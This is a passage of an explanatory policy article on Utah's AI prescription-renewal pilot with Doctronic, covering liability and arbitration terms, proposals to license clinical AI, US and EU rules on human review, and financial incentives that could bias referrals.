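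The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reviewed the terms in its memorandum of 6 May 2026. It objected most strongly to a claim that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The office reasoned that Doctronic was helping to issue real prescriptions and was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It proposed three main changes:

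| Subject | Terms the state reviewed | State's proposal for renewals | Terms on 22 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | The company "cannot be held liable" | Remove the clause and do not replace it | The clause is gone |
| Doctor–patient relationship | The services do not create one | Delete the denial | Each renewal creates one with the named physician |
| Limit on damages | $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater | Do not apply the limit | The limit is the amount of the relevant insurance cover |

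Doctronic made the changes. They appear in the version of its *Terms of Service* dated 27 June 2026, less than eight weeks after the memorandum, and remain in the November version. In slides for the medical licensing board, the State of Utah listed updated terms "to clarify liability" among its improvements to the pilot.

Doctronic therefore did what Utah asked, but Utah had asked only for the removal of the $200 limit, and Doctronic replaced it with another. The terms don't state the amount of insurance or make clear what happens when one fault injures many people. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million per year, and a software error causes ten patients losses of $1 million each. If the yearly limit applied to all of them together, the company would owe $3 million rather than $10 million.

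The new limit protects Doctronic, Inc., but the clause doesn't mention the physician whose name is on the prescription. Under the same terms, each renewal is that physician's practice of medicine "whether or not that physician reviews" it. A patient whose losses exceeded the company's insurance might therefore sue a doctor who had never seen the case. The state's licensing division has promised not to discipline doctors merely for being named on these prescriptions, but that promise doesn't prevent patients from suing. The terms come close to creating a moral crumple zone, although they do allow that a claim may arise from negligent design of the company's technology.

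Patients also agree to take most disputes to private arbitration individually, giving up a jury trial and the option to sue as a group. They can opt out by writing to the company within 30 days of registering or agreeing to the terms. Someone who gets a 90-day renewal on joining and falls ill in the third month will have missed the deadline. Utah's AI office promises that patients keep all their traditional legal remedies. Patients can still bring claims, but most must do so through individual arbitration, which makes it harder for those with the same injury to share the cost of proving a fault in the software.

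People who use only Doctronic's free chatbot have much less protection. For them, the company still denies any doctor–patient relationship and keeps the $200 formula. It also forbids them to use the chatbot for difficulty breathing, chest pain or a suspected stroke. That restriction would have applied to Ruth, who did not realise how bad her breathing was. The software may detect such a case, end the conversation and direct the user to emergency services, but this would help Ruth only if it detected the danger she had missed.

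### Unclear liability and widening scope

Michelle Mello criticised the unclear liability in March, seven weeks before the state's memorandum. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a JAMA Health Forum article, she accepted that many patients struggle to reach a prescriber, that doctors handle emailed requests without pay, and that many long-term prescriptions change little, and she did not reject the pilot. But according to Stanford Law School's summary, she questioned who would answer for errors when Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability. TechTarget reports that she also found Doctronic's contract with the state unclear on this point.

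Utah's AI office now prohibits companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. Each company must also carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside its own money to pay claims. Doctronic already had insurance when the pilot began, and Becker's Hospital Review reported that the company's policy holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. None of this determines how a court would divide a loss between the company and the named doctor.

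Mello's criticism that the state had no plans for independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's results is also out of date. The state has since published early results and brought in outside evaluators. Her concern about lost preventive care still applies. Doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to see the patient, and may then notice something unrelated to the drug, such as an overdue cancer screening. The pilot's limit on the number of refills preserves some of those visits.

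Her other worry was that a tool's scope could widen after approval. Doctronic can use its exemption only for what its proposal covers, but the agreement published by the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) allows the AI office's director to amend the proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division. Officials have used this kind of flexibility to tighten the pilot, by removing two drugs and requiring more reviews for each group of medicines, but they could also use it to add drugs.

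The wider programme has grown quickly, from renewals in January to first prescriptions in October. Holland & Knight reports that for the Expect Fitness pilot, the state agreed not to enforce its telehealth law or parts of its pharmacy, medical and physical therapy laws. Each promise removes one way a regulator could respond to a mistake, so patients depend more on the agreement's conditions and on the courts.

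### Licensing the software

In a Health Affairs article that TechTarget describes, Eric Bressman argues that AI tools that increasingly function like clinicians need a licensing framework, with common standards for when they are ready to practise. He points out that medicine adopted such standards to protect patients from uneven training and unproven practitioners.

A licensing board could have helped Owen by testing the triage software on messages about back pain before any clinic used it, restricting the medical complaints it handled and requiring reports of missed emergencies. After his injury, the board could have suspended the software in every clinic at once. This matters because a fault in widely used software, unlike one doctor's bad habit, can recur wherever clinics have installed it.

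The Cato Institute's *AI in Clinical Practice* opposes this kind of licensing. Cato, a libertarian research organisation, argues that established professionals influence licensing boards to keep competitors out, and that compliance costs hit start-ups and academic projects hardest. It objects on similar grounds to requiring approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It also argues that adults have a right to choose whom or what they consult, though it supports telling them when they are dealing with AI.

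Doctors who sit on boards may lose work to the software they judge, so it is reasonable to worry about self-interest, but this doesn't show that their objections are wrong. Utah's medical board raised specific concerns about missed side effects and interactions, and the state later proposed extra checks for several drugs. A board could also include pharmacists, patients and software experts, and publish its tests so outsiders could see whether it was excluding good products.

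The argument from choice is strongest when people understand what they are choosing. Owen wrote to his clinic and got a reply that a doctor had approved, so he didn't choose software over a doctor.

Licensing software also raises problems that licensing a doctor does not. A developer can change a model overnight, so boards would have to license a particular version and decide which updates need a new test. Examinations are a poor guide to how well a chatbot helps its users, since people in the Oxford trial got far less information from the chatbots than the chatbots could provide. And a board may hesitate to suspend software everywhere if thousands of patients would lose a service on the same day.

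John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI practising alone would have to meet very high standards, just as humans do, and that he doubts it can. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a more permissive bill in Congress, would let AI prescribe drugs if the FDA authorised the system and the state allowed it, according to the Cato Institute. The bill had not had a committee hearing when Cato wrote. Utah's staged pilots already resemble a licence in some ways, but the state's AI office says its agreements do not license companies to practise medicine. Each agreement's conditions bind only one company, so they don't set the common standard Bressman wants.

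### What the rules require a person to do

A licence would determine which tools may practise. Existing rules more often require some human involvement, and they differ in whether a nominal sign-off like Dr Hart's would satisfy them:

| Rule | What it requires | Would a nominal sign-off be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption for decision support | A professional must be able to review the basis for the software's advice | Yes, because the test concerns what she can do |
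| California's AB 3030 | AI messages need a notice and a way to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them | A quick reading probably would be |
| Illinois limits on AI therapy | A licensed professional conducts therapy and approves any AI treatment plan | Possibly for a plan, but not for therapy |
| Nevada limits on AI therapy | AI may not take over a clinician's role in mental health care | No |
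| Texas rule on AI records | Practitioners review AI-made records to the Texas Medical Board's standards | Possibly, if the record looks complete |
| EU AI Act | Overseers of high-risk systems need competence, authority and the ability to override | Not on paper, though a breach could be hard to prove |
| Utah's prescribing pilots | A licensed physician is the prescriber of record | Yes, and later most prescriptions need no individual approval beforehand |

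Under the FDA's January 2026 guidance, software for clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, it lets a professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she need not rely primarily on them. Dr Hart's screen might meet this condition, because she could open Owen's message. The exemption doesn't depend on whether doctors actually review that basis, so a developer could qualify on this point by providing a link that hardly any of them have time to click.

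The exemption covers only software for professionals. A tool that gives recommendations directly to patients may be a medical device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for many low-risk products. Utah's pilots fit these rules awkwardly. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the agency had earlier said the matter was outside its remit. Utah's AI office stresses that its agreements affect only state rules. If neither authority tests the software as a device, patients depend on the state's pilot conditions.

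California's law applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their health. Its exception for reviewed messages can work against the patient. If a practice sends an AI reply about ibuprofen without review, it has to tell the patient that AI wrote it and how to contact a person. If a reviewer reads the reply for 30 seconds and misses the danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin, the practice can leave out both the AI notice and the contact details. A better rule would require the contact details on every message, since including them costs almost nothing.

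Illinois and Nevada go furthest, because they reserve some work for people instead of asking people to approve what software has done. In Illinois, a licensed professional may use AI for support tasks such as notes, but may not let it conduct therapy with a client. Because of these laws, Doctronic's terms bar its free chatbot from responding to mental health concerns in the two states, though users can still book one of its doctors. This prevents the chatbot from replacing a therapist, but it may also leave someone who can't afford an appointment with no answer. The company therefore needs to make sure its refusals still direct people in danger to a crisis line.

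In Texas, doctors who use AI for diagnosis must also tell patients about it. Doctronic makes its disclosure in the terms of service, where few patients are likely to read it. The duty to review records would not have saved Alan, because nothing in his note looked wrong.

Of these rules, the EU AI Act is the hardest to satisfy with a signature alone. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements would be hard to meet on the clinic's one-minute timetable. But the Act doesn't set a minimum time per case or a share of planted errors that reviewers must catch.

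Lawmakers have also postponed these duties. For uses the Act lists as high-risk, including software that triages emergency patients, they now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Until then, European patients have to rely mainly on medical device rules, professional standards and negligence law.

### Who profits from a referral

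None of these rules removes a company's financial interest in where its tool sends patients. A company that sells appointments earns more when its software recommends them, while one that gets a fixed sum per patient, or promises buyers fewer visits, benefits when patients don't come in.

Doctronic has financial incentives both to refer patients and to avoid referring them. Its free chatbot can lead to a paid video visit, so a referral can bring in money. The company discloses in its terms that it and the medical practices that employ its doctors may have a financial interest in one another. In the Utah pilot, however, the company charged $4 per renewal at launch, and each free visit after an escalation costs it money.

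A rough calculation shows how strong the second incentive could be. Suppose that 1,000 people each pay the $4 fee and that a doctor's time on each escalated case costs the company $20, an invented figure:

| Escalations | Fees | Cost of doctors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 (28%, as in the early results) | $4,000 | $5,600 | $1,600 loss |
| 200 (20%) | $4,000 | $4,000 | Break-even |
| 100 (10%) | $4,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 profit |

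On these figures, the company saves as much by avoiding one escalation as it earns from five renewals. Utah would struggle to remove that incentive unless someone else pays for the doctor or the company earns the same whether or not it escalates.

The published evidence doesn't show that either incentive has changed a tool's advice. Utah's reviewers judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious, whereas a company trying to save money would be expected to escalate too little. But doctors were reviewing every renewal in that phase, so the company had less to gain from avoiding escalations. The incentive will matter more when most renewals no longer need a doctor.

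The Portuguese study of Ada's symptom checker is just as hard to interpret. Either a seller's interest or good advice could explain why more patients than planned used the hospital network's primary care appointments. Ada's advertising about avoided emergency visits will appeal to buyers who want to cut costs, but it doesn't show that the tool under-refers.

Over-referral for profit is an old problem among human doctors. The US Stark law restricts doctors from referring Medicare patients for certain services to businesses in which they have a financial interest. The law regulates referrals by physicians, so it does not cover a chatbot that recommends its owner's video service.

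Researchers could fairly easily test whether a company's financial interests affect its tool's advice. They could send identical cases to the tool with its booking service switched on and off, or compare its advice before and after a change in how the company earns money. Doctors who don't know which version produced each answer would judge whether the patient needed a clinician. If the version that earns money from bookings referred more patients who didn't need a clinician, or the cost-saving version referred fewer who did, a regulator would have evidence of bias that an overall accuracy score could hide.
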